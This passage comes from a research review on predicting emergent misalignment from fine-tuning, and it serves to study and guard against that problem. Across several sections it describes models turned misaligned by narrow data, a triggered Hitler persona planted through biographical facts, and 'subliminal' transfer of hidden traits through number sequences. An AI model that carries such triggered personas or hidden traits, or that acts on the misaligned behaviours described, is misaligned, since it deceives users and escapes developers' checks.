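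However, fitting this regression requires first fine-tuning the model and scoring its answers to hundreds of questions. It then forecasts answers to new questions in that finished run, not the results of a new run. That could save some testing, as Mukherjee and colleagues' method does. A fairer test would fit the regression to one run and predict another. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test, although they had suitable data, since both copies of Qwen2.5-Coder answered the same 320 questions.

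The baseline was also easy to beat, because it guessed the average for every question. Some questions are more likely than others to draw harmful answers, and the regression may only be detecting this difference. A better baseline would be another language model's rating of how easily each question could lead to harm.

The pretrained model's answers provide a prediction that doesn't depend on fine-tuning results. Where the pretrained model gave more harmful answers, the fine-tuned model tended to do so too, but the correlation averaged only 0.30 on the two larger sets of questions, enough to explain about 9% of the variation. On 24 versions of Betley and colleagues' questions, the correlation was not statistically significant in any of 16 cases.

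Such a prediction can be very misleading, as it is for the model trained on insecure code. The pretrained model scored 67.9 for harmlessness, one of its lowest scores, on the question from a user who has had enough of her husband, but the fine-tuned model scored 93.7. The fine-tuned model's lowest score was 73.7, when it was asked for ways to make money quickly in an answer laid out as code. The pretrained model had scored 95.7 on that question.

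### Overlap between training and test questions

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each test question resembles the training prompts inside the original model:

$$\text{overlap}_i = \frac{\lVert P(a_i-\mu)\rVert}{\lVert a_i-\mu\rVert}$$

Here μ is the average activation over the training prompts, and P keeps only the part of the activation along the directions in which those prompts vary most. If aᵢ − μ is (3, 4) and the training prompts vary only along the first axis, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

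The researchers compared this overlap with how the activations shifted during fine-tuning. Activations for questions with a higher overlap shifted more like those for the training prompts. With 128 directions and activations from a middle layer at the last token, a curve fitted to the overlap explained 84% of the variation in this similarity. Random directions explained only about 3%. The overlap explained only 26% at the last layer, and 25% at the middle layer when the researchers averaged over all the tokens.

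Overlap probably works because similarity of activations is one of the two factors in the tangent kernel. It is therefore a promising measure of where fine-tuning will have an effect, and it can be calculated without a fine-tuned model. But a shift in activations isn't necessarily harmful, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether overlap predicts the harmlessness scores. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a model's activations drifted back and forth during fine-tuning both when its alignment was improving and when it was getting worse.

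Li and colleagues found that answers tended to be less evil on prompts farther from the training prompts. This comes closer to a forecast of harm, although they chose the best layer after seeing the results. The measurements in both studies concern where misalignment will be strongest if it occurs, and they don't predict whether the training data will cause it.

Even simple predictors do fairly well on that question. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, so predicting "no consistent misalignment" for every model would have been right for ten of them. Larger models tended to become more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. A model's size is known before training, so a forecast from activations should at least do better than a forecast from size.

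How well the model learns the bad examples also matters, but developers can't measure this before training. In Zhang and colleagues' learning-rate experiments, the final training loss had a correlation of 0.84 with alignment on the 320 harmfulness questions. A forecast could include the planned learning rate and number of steps, which give some idea of the final loss.

Even an accurate forecast of overall harm could leave out much of what a developer needs to know. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently.

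### Scoring the training answers

The secure and insecure code datasets contain the same requests, so a forecast also has to consider the answers. One way is to estimate how much each training answer would push the model towards a trait, such as evil, whose direction v in activation space is already known.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how to derive such a score from gradients. They begin with an influence function, which estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. It multiplies the gradient of the behaviour by the gradient of the training example, with a correction for curvature. Kowal and colleagues take the behaviour to be the model's activation along v. If we ignore the curvature and the way in which a change to one input affects another, what remains is roughly proportional to

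$$\text{score}(x) = v \cdot \bigl[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\bigr]$$

where y is the training answer to prompt x, y′ is the answer the model would already give, and a is the activation for each. Suppose two training answers both reach 5 along the evil direction. If the model's own answers reach 4 and 1, the scores are 1 and 4, so the second example should change the model more. A cheaper version leaves out the model's own answer and would score both examples as 5.

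Neither version requires fine-tuning the model. Kowal and colleagues tested them on datasets in which half the examples were bad. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and trained again. Both versions worked well on bad medical advice and misaligned opinions. They did worse on faulty solutions to school maths problems, where the faster version sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. Full influence functions were more reliable in such cases but took about eight times as long as the slower version and 20 times as long as the faster one.

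The derivation suggests that this is because the simplified scores leave out how strongly a change to one input affects another. That is the part of the tangent kernel that links a maths problem to a question about revenge. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that every training example affects the test questions equally. This may matter little when the training data are similar to the test questions, but emergent misalignment is mostly of interest when they differ.

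### Gradients before and after training

Full gradients include this link, so they might do better. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested them on Betley and colleagues' code datasets. They collected harmful answers to non-coding questions from two models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They then scored each of the 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples by how similar its gradient was to those of the harmful answers. If the gradients explain the misalignment, the insecure examples should score higher.

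The table shows how often a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one. Chance is 0.5.

| Model | Gradients before fine-tuning | Gradients after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The gradients separated the two datasets fairly well in Mistral after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they did little better than chance in Qwen and separated the datasets in the wrong direction in Mistral. Smaller versions of the original Qwen model scored no higher than 0.590. This method would have given a developer with only the original model almost no warning, even with examples of the harmful answers to look for.

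This may be consistent with the stable tangent kernel that Wang and colleagues reported, because their measure could miss a change in the small part of the kernel that links code to harmful answers. Reddy and colleagues' method may also have lost some of the signal, because it uses only the last four blocks of layers and compresses the gradients heavily. The figures from after fine-tuning may be too high. The models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, which could make the gradients differ for reasons unrelated to misalignment.

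Developers could also try to make the initial gradients more reliable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a penalty that keeps the weights close to their original values, so that the kernel stays constant. The paper uses the kernel to predict how well different fine-tuning choices will perform, not their side effects.

Gradients from a finished run are still useful for finding which examples caused the misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on wrong career advice, and it gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. They used gradients from this misaligned model to rank the examples by influence, then retrained the original model with some of them removed. The rate fell to about 40% when they removed the most influential fifth and rose to almost 55% when they removed the least influential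 fifth. Removing a random fifth made little difference. The rankings worked best in the model that had produced them, so which examples matter most seems to depend partly on the model. A forecast that averages over a whole dataset would miss these differences.

Reddy and colleagues had more success with a less demanding prediction. They used an ordinary small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to score all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset, by how similar their gradients were to those of unsafe answers. They removed the highest-scoring 20% and trained three other models on the rest. They tested these models with an attack that adds a specially chosen string of characters to harmful requests. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent.

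| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Olmo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38 | 48 |
| Without the 20% a language model rated least safe | 47.3 | 39 | 46 |
| Without the 20% chosen by gradient | 37 | 30 | 41 |

This comes close to meeting all three conditions for a forecast. The researchers calculated the scores before training and tested them on new runs with other models, where filtering by score worked better than random removal or a language model's reading of the data. But the forecast is coarse, predicting only that a model trained on the filtered data will be harder to attack. The scores also have limits as a ranking, since removing 40% of the data instead of 20% brought the success rate in Llama back up to 39%. Answers that comply with harmful requests may also be more directly related to ordinary helpful answers than remarks about enslaving humans are to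 insecure code, which would make this kind of spillover easier to predict.

### A stronger result for facts

The best forecast from activations so far concerns knowledge. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) invented facts that depend on facts a model already knows. In one example, they assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe, and taught the model the animals for some places, including Paris, without mentioning continents. They then tested whether the model would also choose the crab for Munich.

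Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how easily a linear classifier could read the continent from the model's activations for each place. They did the same for 70 such relations in 11 models. Within each model, this measure correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how often the model later chose the right label for new places or other items. It also predicted success better than the model's ability to state the original facts. When the researchers controlled for that ability, the number of examples, the number of possible answers and how common the items were in pretraining text, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82.

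The researchers fixed the classifier's settings in advance and chose its layer without using the results of fine-tuning, so the high correlation isn't due to picking the best of many measurements. The correlation fits Tenenbaum and Griffiths' theory, in which a learner extends a property to everything in a category it already has in mind. Fine-tuning seems to readily use categories that are easy to read from the activations.

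The same approach might work for behaviour. One could measure how easily a classifier can detect "harmful advice" in different models' activations before training, then test whether the models where this is easier become more broadly misaligned after training. But Mehri and Schütze knew which category linked the training examples to the test cases, because they had built the new facts from it. A developer with a new dataset would first have to guess which category the model will use, and it may be one they would not think to check, as with the goblins at OpenAI.

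## Forecasts from earlier runs, from experts and from the model itself

Developers who can't guess which category a model will use can still make a forecast, for example by training a different model on the data first or by asking experts or a language model. A forecast from activations is worth the extra work only if it does better than these methods.

### A line from one subject to another

Mukherjee and colleagues found a simple relationship between how often a behaviour appears on the subject of the training data and how often it appears on other subjects. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, from four families, on answers that showed one of two personas. For the unsafe persona, they trained on bad advice about medicine or extreme sports and also tested on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. For sycophancy, they trained on legal or medical questions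 and also tested on finance, security and sport. They varied the learning rate by a factor of a million, so some models hardly learned the behaviour and others almost always showed it.

The relationship is a straight line once both rates have gone through the probit transform. This replaces a percentage with a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, such that the given percentage of the curve lies below that position. So 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If Φ is the share of the curve below a given position, the transform is its inverse, and the line is

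$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where p_in is the rate on the training subject and p_out is the rate on the other subject. For unsafe advice spreading from medicine to cybersecurity in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the slope β was about 0.77. Suppose the intercept α is −0.5. If a model gives unsafe medical advice 90% of the time, its position on the curve is 1.28. The prediction for cybersecurity is 0.77 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.49, which corresponds to a rate of 69%. Medical rates of 50% and 10% would give 31% and 7%.

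A shared trait could produce such a line. Suppose training sets a single level of unsafety, m, and a question gets an unsafe answer whenever m exceeds that question's threshold. If the thresholds within each subject follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the rate of unsafe answers is Φ((m − μ)/σ). Eliminating m from the equations for the two subjects gives a straight line with

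$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_{\text{in}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}}$$

On this account, the line would depend on the questions and not on the model, which may be why different models fall near the same line. With all five models pooled, R² (the share of variation that the line explains) was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs of subjects in the main results. The wide range of learning rates partly explains these high values, because when some runs have almost no effect and others a very large one, the rates measured on any two affected subjects will be strongly correlated.

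When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model from a line fitted to the others, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, although the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. In seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line predicted worse than using the held-out model's average every time. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct was the clearest exception, with a slope from extreme sports to medicine of only 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. Its medical advice therefore worsened much less for the same worsening in its sports advice.

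The rates also depend heavily on how the answers are judged. Of the same 547,156 answers, 25.4% were classed as unsafe under the study's usual instructions and 4.3% as misaligned under Betley and colleagues' instructions. Both sets of instructions produced roughly straight lines with similar slopes, but a forecaster would need to judge the old and new runs the same way.

### Changing the slope

Developers often limit how much fine-tuning changes a model by using weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, or a smaller LoRA add-on. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, neither changed the slope of spillover against learning of the trained behaviour by more than 0.13. These settings reduced spillover mainly by making the model learn less of the trained behaviour.

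The choice of layers made more difference. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. For unsafe advice, training the last three gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the slope from medicine to cybersecurity was 0.60 for the last three layers, compared with about 0.77 for either the first three or the whole model. With the same intercept as before, lowering the slope to 0.60 would reduce the cybersecurity rate from 69% to 61% when the medical rate is 90%, but raise it from 7% to 10% when the medical rate is 10%. A lower slope therefore reduces the spread to cybersecurity only when the model has learned the medical behaviour well.

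The same pattern appeared when the researchers paired runs with nearly the same rate of unsafe advice on the training subject, where one run had trained the first three layers and the other the last three. Training the last three layers produced less unsafe advice on other subjects in 63% of pairs, and the median difference was only 2 percentage points. When both rates on the training subject were at least 50%, it produced less in 94% of pairs, and the median difference was 28 points.

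For sycophancy, the choice of layers hardly mattered, and models were about as sycophantic on other subjects as on the one they were trained on. Azarbal and colleagues found that the subject mattered, but they trained a small model only to confirm correct answers. The models here learned to endorse false and risky beliefs directly, which may have made the behaviour spread more evenly.

It isn't clear why later layers produce less spillover of unsafe advice. If a single level of unsafety fully explained the spillover, the slope would depend only on the questions, not on the choice of layers. When Mukherjee and colleagues instead added a direction for unsafe advice to the original model's activations, one layer at a time, the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The judge is unlikely to be the cause, because slopes also fell with depth on a reading test that they scored against reference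 answers.

Forecasting with the line requires earlier runs on the same two subjects and the new run's rate on the training subject, which isn't known in advance. A developer could assume that training will succeed and enter a rate such as 90%, but only for a behaviour they already know is in the data. The study also doesn't derive the slope or intercept from any measure of similarity. If similarity between two subjects' activations before training predicted these numbers, developers could forecast spillover to subjects that nobody had tested.

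### Earlier runs on other models

Hunter and colleagues studied spillover between traits instead of subjects. They chose 24 traits, including narcissism, risk-taking and care for the user, fine-tuned models on 50 example answers for one trait at a time, and measured how the other traits changed. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The table shows how well different forecasts ranked the changes.

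| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with measured spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average change in the same model's other runs | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best predictions | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples meant to teach no trait | 0.34 |
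| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own predictions | 0.24 |

The third row is an important baseline because its forecast does not depend on which trait the new run is meant to teach. If most earlier runs made a model care less about the user, the forecast is that the next one will too. A similarity measure would have to do better than 0.58 to show that it captures something specific to the trained trait. The researchers did not include a forecast from activations in this comparison.

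Earlier runs are most useful when they use the same training method. Reinforcement learning runs on the other models best predicted spillover from reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.63. The size of the spillover was also fairly regular. On average, other traits changed by about a quarter as much as the trained trait, and they changed more when it did.

These correlations may be somewhat inflated, because Hunter and colleagues left out 24 of the 240 runs, those in which the intended trait had barely changed. A forecaster would not know in advance which runs to leave out. The researchers also ran each combination only once, and some pairs of traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, are related by definition.

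Even an earlier version of the same model can be a poor predictor of how a later version will respond to the same fine-tuning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes fine-tuning copies of a model on insecure code, with each copy taken from a different stage of pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect reversed repeatedly as pretraining went on. Fine-tuning on bad advice may cause misalignment more consistently. Nadaf cites a study in which it misaligned models pretrained on each of four different data mixtures.

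Earlier runs can also show which datasets do the most harm. When Haseeb and Tahir tested their three small models on 168 questions outside the training subjects, the rate of misaligned answers was 34.5% after training on financial advice, 27.3% after sports advice and 26.8% after medical advice. The order was the same in their nine-question test, but the rates were 12 to 16 percentage points higher. In both tests, the clearest difference was between financial advice and the other two. A ranking of datasets may therefore carry over to a new test better than the rates do. Another problem with such rates, Domingues and colleagues point out, is that a general loss of ability can be hard to tell apart from misalignment.

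### Prompts in place of training

Researchers can forecast spillover from fine-tuning by requesting a trait in the original model's system prompt and observing which other traits appear with it. These forecasts have a correlation of 0.58 with actual spillover, which makes this one of the better methods that require no training.

Putting training examples in the prompt gave less consistent results, although it seems closer to fine-tuning. Hunter and colleagues put eight examples of one trait in the prompt and measured the models' other traits. The results had a correlation of 0.67 with spillover from fine-tuning in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, but only 0.16 in the version trained as an assistant, the kind most developers would want to test.

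Models can also draw different conclusions from the same material depending on whether it is in the prompt or in the fine-tuning data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two using Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one test, the data gave the names of fictional celebrities followed by their descriptions, and the model had to give the name that matched a description. It was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but almost always wrong after ordinary fine-tuning. A forecast based on its answers with the data in the prompt would have predicted learning that did not happen. With insecure code, such a forecast can miss a change that does happen, because fine-tuning can produce broad misalignment that the same examples in a prompt do not.

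One possible remedy is to train a model to predict its own generalization. Researchers fine-tune copies of the model on many datasets, record the copies' answers to questions on other subjects, and then train the original to give those answers when shown only a few examples from the corresponding dataset. In early tests on harmful advice, this worked in a model with four billion parameters but not in one with half a billion. However, a person could probably have predicted how the copies would generalize in these tests.

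### What experts expected

Experts did not predict emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues asked experts what they expected before publishing the results, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the responses showed the effect was highly unexpected. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the survey was small and that people tried to predict the result without being told it was surprising. He did not know of any theory that had predicted the effect.

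This is useful evidence about one striking result, but weak evidence about how well experts forecast in general. The researchers asked about this experiment because its result had surprised them, and an expert who is usually right could still fail to predict such a result. A fair test would also include many runs in which little happened.

A more general forecast uses what psychologists know about people. Hunter and colleagues matched the models' traits to human ones and had Claude Opus 5.5 predict spillover from the known correlations between the human traits. The predictions were better for traits with a close human equivalent, such as narcissism, than for self-preservation or styles of reasoning. They also missed some large effects. For example, training a model to sound more certain made it much less agreeable, although the prediction based on human data was almost no change.

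### Asking a language model

Hunter and colleagues gave Claude descriptions of eight theories of generalization, including the idea that similar traits have similar directions in activation space. None clearly made its predictions more accurate than when it could use any approach. They also asked the original versions of the fine-tuned models whether each trait would rise, fall or stay the same. Those models were right about 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude.

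*Alignment Forecasting* describes a larger test, in which a forecaster estimates the probability that a dataset will make a particular model more prone to a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on various datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure with multiple-choice questions. They counted an increase in a failure only if it was larger than the typical increase after harmless training. For the final test, they held out the five most capable models and nine of the datasets.

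Each forecaster's score is how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the failure emerged than to one where it did not, so chance is 0.5. Leading language models that read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models predicting their own behaviour scored 0.448. They were also weaker models than the other forecasters, so their score may not mean that models have no advantage in predicting their own behaviour.

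A more structured method scored 0.801. One language model searched the dataset for anything that might encourage bad behaviour, and another step rated how strongly the data pushed towards each failure. A logistic regression then combined four numbers:

- the rating for the failure in question
- the highest rating for any failure
- how often that failure had emerged in earlier runs
- how often the target model already chose the bad answer

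The regression relied mostly on the highest rating for any failure. A dataset that strongly encouraged one kind of misbehaviour was therefore likely to produce others. This fits the evidence that separately trained misaligned models share a trait.

The earlier runs also made the probabilities more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.134. Failures emerged in about 22% of the test cases, so someone who knew this and gave every case a probability of 22% would have had an error of about 0.173. When the researchers gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol without the regression, it ranked cases almost as well (0.785), but its probabilities were less accurate, with an error of 0.206.

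This method comes close to meeting all three conditions for a forecast. It uses measurements from before the run, it worked on new models and new data, and it beat simple baselines, including a majority vote among other models trained on the same dataset. However, the 426 test cases come from only 27 fine-tuning runs, and six of the nine datasets are versions of the same collection of conversations. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove risky training examples, multiple-choice results often improved, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. The method also requires someone to name the failure in advance, so it would not have warned OpenAI about goblins.

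*Alignment Forecasting* does not compare this method with forecasts from activations, because many of the target models are proprietary and outsiders can't record their activations. Reading the data works for those models too.

### Detecting side effects after training

Some methods described as prediction find side effects only after training. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents one that compares a model before and after fine-tuning. It is useful to someone who has both versions of the model but not the training data.

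They run both versions on about 200 million tokens of ordinary text and train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct both sets of activations from a shared list of features. They then estimate how strongly each feature contributes to each version. A feature that contributes more after fine-tuning may indicate a new or stronger behaviour, and one that contributes less may indicate lost knowledge. Another language model describes the features and sorts them into categories.

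The paper's abstract reports accuracy of up to 95%. This applies mainly to models that researchers had deliberately made to forget hazardous knowledge, where the method identified which other subjects the models had become worse at. For emergent misalignment from insecure code, the results section gives an accuracy of 68.2%, but the introduction gives 50%. Even the higher figure is hard to interpret, because a method that flagged every case would have scored 100%. The method made no false alarms, and its accuracy equalled the share of real side effects it found, which can happen only if every case in the test had a side effect.

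Kassem and colleagues also tested a model that had become less safe after training on ordinary instructions. Their method was 92.9% accurate, but GPT-4o scored 94.1% by guessing from the kind of training, and the developer could have asked for that guess before training the model.

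## Spread that similarity does not explain

Most of the forecasts so far rely on some comparison between the training data and the cases being predicted. In several experiments, though, a behaviour spread between texts with nothing obvious in common, or the usual tests did not detect it. Researchers may have measured similarity in the wrong place, or the model may have generalized on some basis other than similarity.

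### Tokens that every conversation shares

Chat software wraps each user's question in a template, a fixed set of tokens that mark where each turn begins, often with a standard system prompt. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues suggested that emergent misalignment "piggybacks" on what the model stores at these tokens and so spreads to questions unlike the training data.

For each token it reads, a model stores numbers called keys and values in a KV cache, which it consults when it writes later tokens. According to Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, Zhao's team restored a misaligned model's alignment by replacing its cache for everything before the user's question with the original model's. Training with a penalty that kept the keys and values at template tokens close to the original model's also reduced the unwanted spread.

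Loos and Eberle swapped caches between original and fine-tuned models in both directions, using three models and 12 fine-tuning tasks. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none on its own, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's cache. Habits such as always answering in German also transferred well, while skills such as extracting records from text mostly did not. When they extended the swap one token at a time, the words of the user's question usually made little difference. Transfer jumped at a few tokens in the system prompt and template, especially the last one before the answer. These tokens were identical in every training example. The model relied less on its cache after full fine-tuning or training at a higher learning rate, so shared tokens may matter less then.

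This spread seems to come from similarity at tokens that some measures omit. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations at the shared tokens before a question are the same whether the question is about code or marriage. The tangent kernel includes those tokens, but a centred measure, or one that compares only the words of the questions, leaves them out. Shared tokens could therefore explain why a behaviour spreads to distant questions at all, but not why some of those questions get more harmful answers than others.

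Templates can't fully explain the spread, because fine-tuning also changes how a model processes text without them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations on the first five tokens of random web text before and after fine-tuning. When the researchers added the average difference to a fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text, the output resembled the training data. With this difference added, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks in reply to an unrelated request. The researchers attribute the difference to concepts shared by all the training examples, and found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed it.

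Training answers can also share a tone. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) looked for the tokens in bad medical advice that lead to misalignment. They scored each token by how much more probable it had become in a model misaligned by this advice. They then trained smaller models on the same answers, without letting them learn from the highest-scoring 40% of tokens. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to non-medical questions.

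| Tokens used for training | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| All but a random 40% | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| All but the highest-scoring 40% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Few of the high-scoring tokens were medical terms. Many were words that made the advice sound more certain than it should, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe". This pattern remained in Llama after the researchers controlled for how unexpected each word was, but it mostly disappeared in Qwen. Advice on any subject can sound overconfident, which may be one reason bad advice spreads so evenly across subjects.

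The experiment is inconclusive because the high-scoring tokens were also the ones the original model found hardest to predict. Leaving them out removed much of what there was to learn and raised the Llama model's perplexity on new examples of the bad advice from 6.3 to 12.5. Some of the fall in misalignment may therefore reflect weaker training. Each result also comes from a single run.

### A character inferred from separate facts

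Betley and colleagues use the term "weird generalization" for cases where a model seems to draw a broad conclusion from narrow facts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. The 90 questions all ask for answers in an unusual format. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a prompt asked for that format. When one did, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions.

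Liking Wagner is harmless, so comparing each training answer separately with a harmful answer would give little warning. The answers are connected because one person fits them all. If each answer is true of one public figure in ten, independently of the others, six answers together fit only one in a million. This is an example of the size principle, with Hitler as a very small category that contains every example. It also resembles how people generalize by a rule.

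The model may still have learned the persona without a rule. Training on the Wagner answer could make many characters slightly more probable, including Hitler and various opera lovers. The next answer would favour a different group that also includes Hitler. Over 90 examples, the effects on Hitler would add up, while those on most other characters would not. A forecast that summed gradients over the whole dataset might then detect the persona, even though no single example revealed it.

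Shuffling the facts could test whether the misalignment comes from the individual facts or from the character they describe together. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses this control in experiments that evoke historical figures by putting facts about them in the prompt. The control replaces some of those facts with facts about other figures, so that no single person fits the list. If a model fine-tuned on a shuffled list became just as misaligned as one fine-tuned on the original list, the individual facts would be responsible.

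Similarity seems to explain much better which prompts brought out the persona. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which made the odd answers seem acceptable. In nine of ten runs, the resulting models called themselves Hitler nearly every time with that prompt and almost never without a system prompt. Some also did so when told "When roleplaying, be funny!", and even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Following that last instruction would have meant avoiding the persona, so the shared words seem to have mattered more than the meaning. The results varied greatly between runs, and with a different training prompt the persona returned only under very similar wording.

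### Traits passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a behaviour from training text that has no visible connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". Researchers remove any output that refers to the trait and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, typically about 10,000 examples. The student sometimes shows a preference for cats afterwards.

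Cloud and colleagues explained this by the fact that teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose that a change Δ to those weights gave the teacher its trait. If f is one of the model's outputs on a number sequence, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about ∇f·Δ. A student that trains to close this gap, using squared error, takes the step

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{student}} \approx \eta\,(\nabla f\cdot\Delta)\,\nabla f, \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{student}}\cdot\Delta \approx \eta\,(\nabla f\cdot\Delta)^2 \;\geq\; 0$$

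The square can't be negative, so under this approximation the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about.

A single example can still strengthen or weaken the trait. Suppose Δ is (1, 2) and the second weight controls fondness for cats. If the gradient ∇f for one number output is (1, 0.1), then ∇f·Δ is 1.2 and the student's second weight rises by 0.12η. If ∇f for another output is (1, −0.1), then ∇f·Δ is 0.8 and the weight falls by 0.08η. Together, the two examples raise the second weight by 0.04η and the first by 2η. The trait therefore grows slowly over many examples, because the increases slightly outweigh the decreases.

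Training on one task can improve another even when their gradients are only slightly similar. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), student models learned to match only a teacher's auxiliary outputs, not its labels for images of handwritten digits. They still classified about 55% of new digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The gradients for the auxiliary task and digit recognition pointed in similar directions on 78% of steps, but their cosine similarity averaged only 0.0075. Anyone comparing the tasks before training would probably have considered them unrelated.

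The argument has limits. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it guarantees only the first step, close to the shared starting point. In the experiments with numbers, the teacher's trait also often comes from a system prompt rather than from a change to its weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that such a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a vector in a similar direction.

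*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) works out how one training example moves the student along a trait's direction d in activation space:

$$\Delta c \approx \eta\, d^{\top} J J^{\top} \varphi$$

Here c is the activation's position along d, φ is the direction in which moving the activation makes the training example more probable, and J holds the rates at which the activation changes with each weight. This is another form of the tangent kernel. Training on a list of numbers can strengthen a model's fondness for cats if the list's φ is even slightly aligned with d after multiplication by JJᵀ, which stretches φ most along the directions in which weight changes move the activation most.

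If similarity inside the model controls this transfer, related traits should gain too. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested this with sets of 30 colours, animals, cities and other traits. They trained a student on each teacher's output and measured how much more probable each trait in the set became. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 56% a trait from the same group did, such as another shade of green. So there is a generalization gradient over colours, even when the training text contains only numbers.

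Although the text looked unrelated to the trait, Zhao and Zhong could partly predict this pattern without training a student. They recorded how the instruction to like emerald changed the teacher's activations just before it wrote any numbers. They then added 0.3 times that change to the original model's activations while it answered questions about its favourite colour. Across 12 combinations of traits and training methods in Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting shifts in preference correlated with the actual transfer at 0.35 to 0.81. Comparing how two instructions changed the probabilities the model assigned to the numbers gave correlations of 0.28 to 0.72.

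A shared starting model helps transfer a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia models and larger OLMo models. They counted a run as showing transfer if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did. The table gives the share of runs that showed transfer and the median rise in that probability among those runs.

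| Teacher and student | Runs showing transfer | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
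| OLMo, different initial weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

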